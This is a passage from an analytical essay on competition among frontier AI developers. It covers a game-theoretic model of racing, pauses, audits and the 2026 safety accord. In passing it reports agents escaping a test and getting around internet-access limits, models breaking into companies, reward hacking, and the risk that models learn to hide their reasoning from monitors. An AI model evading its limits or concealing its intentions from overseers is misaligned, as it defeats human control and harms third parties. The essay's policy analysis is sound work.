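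In 2025 Anthropic promised a similar argument, an "affirmative case", for any model able to do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. Version 3.0 raised the threshold to a model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one. It recommends that the industry provide a strong argument for safety at that point, but no longer commits Anthropic to providing one.

### Why one developer's restraint achieves less

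*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) illustrates Anthropic's argument about competition. Li Gan extends the hazard equation from his work on pauses to three rival developers, who each decide how much of their computing power to spend on building stronger models. Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all three.

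Gan asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the total hazard before a developer would accept it. If a rule binds all three, the reduction only has to exceed r, the monthly cost of waiting for future income, which he sets at 0.25 percent. A developer that chooses for itself requires

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of developers, κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the total is 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 percent, which is 33 times the figure under the common rule. The 0.75 is three times r because each developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The 7.5 is the value of getting ahead of the others. If another month would reduce the total hazard by 3 percent, all three developers would accept the delay under a common rule, but each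 would refuse it if acting alone.

| | Computing power spent on stronger models | Months until AI surpasses human scientists | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| A common rule allows at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| One slows down and two race | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 69 for one, about 20 for the others | 57% |

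A developer that slows down alone achieves only about 27 percent of the reduction in risk that the common rule would bring, mainly because two of the three sources of danger remain. The risk would still be about 61 percent if the rivals did not react at all. In Gan's model they slow down somewhat, which lowers the risk to 57 percent.

These numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and Gan chose κ so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on stronger models. The model therefore does not predict how fast developers will race. If the risk from racing is 25 percent rather than 75, a common rule reduces it to about 4 percent, and a developer acting alone needs about 7 times as much benefit from a month's delay instead of 33 times. The developers in the model also earn nothing from customers before the end and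 cannot change their plans when they learn something new.

The model concerns speed and holds each developer's spending on safety fixed, so it is more relevant to a safeguard that takes months to prepare than to one that only adds to running costs. Developers may also spend too little on safety research. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) notes that a developer pays for such research upfront while competitors share the benefit, and that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage the reputation of the whole industry, including its careful members.

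Trout suggests requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally with a specialised insurer that they own together. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to demand precautions before one happens. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business. The insurer would also have to set prices without data on past losses, a version of the FAA's problem with collisions that had not yet occurred.

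### What changed after the summer of 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). In September, after further breaches, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. In one of those breaches, an agent got around limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI later said that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

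On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next one from November to January. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research, so that people would have time to check the model before it helped improve its successors. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei said the delay was proactive and did not follow an incident. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from capability work to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow, and that smaller research projects continued.

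Anthropic's delay is the better example of acting in advance, because nothing had just gone wrong with the model it postponed. The delay also went further than the February 2026 policy required, unless the company believed it had a significant lead. But it does not show a developer acting without any prior accidents, because four months earlier Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had broken into three companies.

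OpenAI's use of monitors that read a model's written reasoning follows the pattern of TCAS more closely. In March 2025, its own researchers published evidence that a second model could catch reward hacking much more reliably by reading this reasoning than by watching actions alone. They also warned that punishing a model for suspicious reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions. Sixteen months later, such monitors were not running on the test from which the agents escaped. OpenAI has since used them more widely, so the incident seems to have sped up the adoption of an existing method.

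On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the President. According to Gan, each company agreed to have internal controls on its models, a team to make sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. The companies wrote that they were "committed to doing this", but the accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It does not require them to publish what the auditors find, and it sets no limit on how fast they develop new models.

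Gan thinks the audits could reduce risk if they lead developers to do more safety work, but he expects developers to use part of the benefit to go faster. In his model, when every developer raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, they also put more into stronger AI models. The risk falls from 75 to 54 percent, but it falls to 4 percent if a common rule also limits their speed.

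Most of the changes since the summer use methods that already existed, and most of the evidence that developers made these changes comes from the developers themselves.

| Change | Was the method new? | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses in training at OpenAI | No, safety policies had provided for pauses since 2023 | OpenAI's announcements |
| Delay of Anthropic's next model | No | Anthropic's announcement |
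| Monitors that read models' reasoning | No, research appeared in 2025 | OpenAI's account |
| Outside evaluators working inside a developer | Partly, since they would have access like an employee's | Anthropic says they have begun work |
| Automated search for ways around the weapons classifiers | Partly | Anthropic's comparison with outside testers |
| 14-day wait before a new model does AI research | Apparently | Anthropic's promise |
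| Audits under the White House Accord | No, other industries use outside auditors | Signatures |

Some of this evidence is fairly specific. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October the company met a published goal nearly three months early. It had built an automated system to look for ways around its biological weapons classifiers and compared the results with those of outsiders who had competed for rewards between April and September. But Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result. Anthropic says that in April it had given the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. Evaluators with regular access could provide better evidence if they are free to publish what they find.

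### Rewards for adopting a safeguard early

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says hiring can give AI developers a reason to adopt safeguards even without an accident or a law. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and thinks customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

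This would give developers the immediate reward that prevention usually lacks. But Amodei has an obvious interest in the claim and gives no figures. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but suspects that some candidates mention a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic. He also objects that Anthropic has to build powerful models to have this influence, which makes its competitors hurry too. He considers even Anthropic's own standards far too low.

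Anthropic's shares rose after it announced the six-week delay, less than two weeks after the company went public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The rise suggests that caution does not always lower a developer's share price, but share prices can rise for many reasons, and six weeks is far shorter than the pauses Gan considers.

Amodei does not think voluntary measures are enough. He wants laws that require risk assessments, tests by government or licensed outsiders, and evaluators inside each company. The laws would also limit the overall pace of development and the use of AI to improve itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by that date.

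A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers be required to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They want the whole industry to share these standards so that careful companies do not fall behind. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* points out that Altman and Brockman suggested no way to enforce the standards, and reports that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the company's September pause had ended.

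OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next fragment a one in ten chance, its perplexity is 10, and better models score lower. A perplexity threshold is more precise than asking whether a model gives "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect the improvement from letting a model reason before it answers. OpenAI calculated its published figures from its private code, so outsiders cannot check them.
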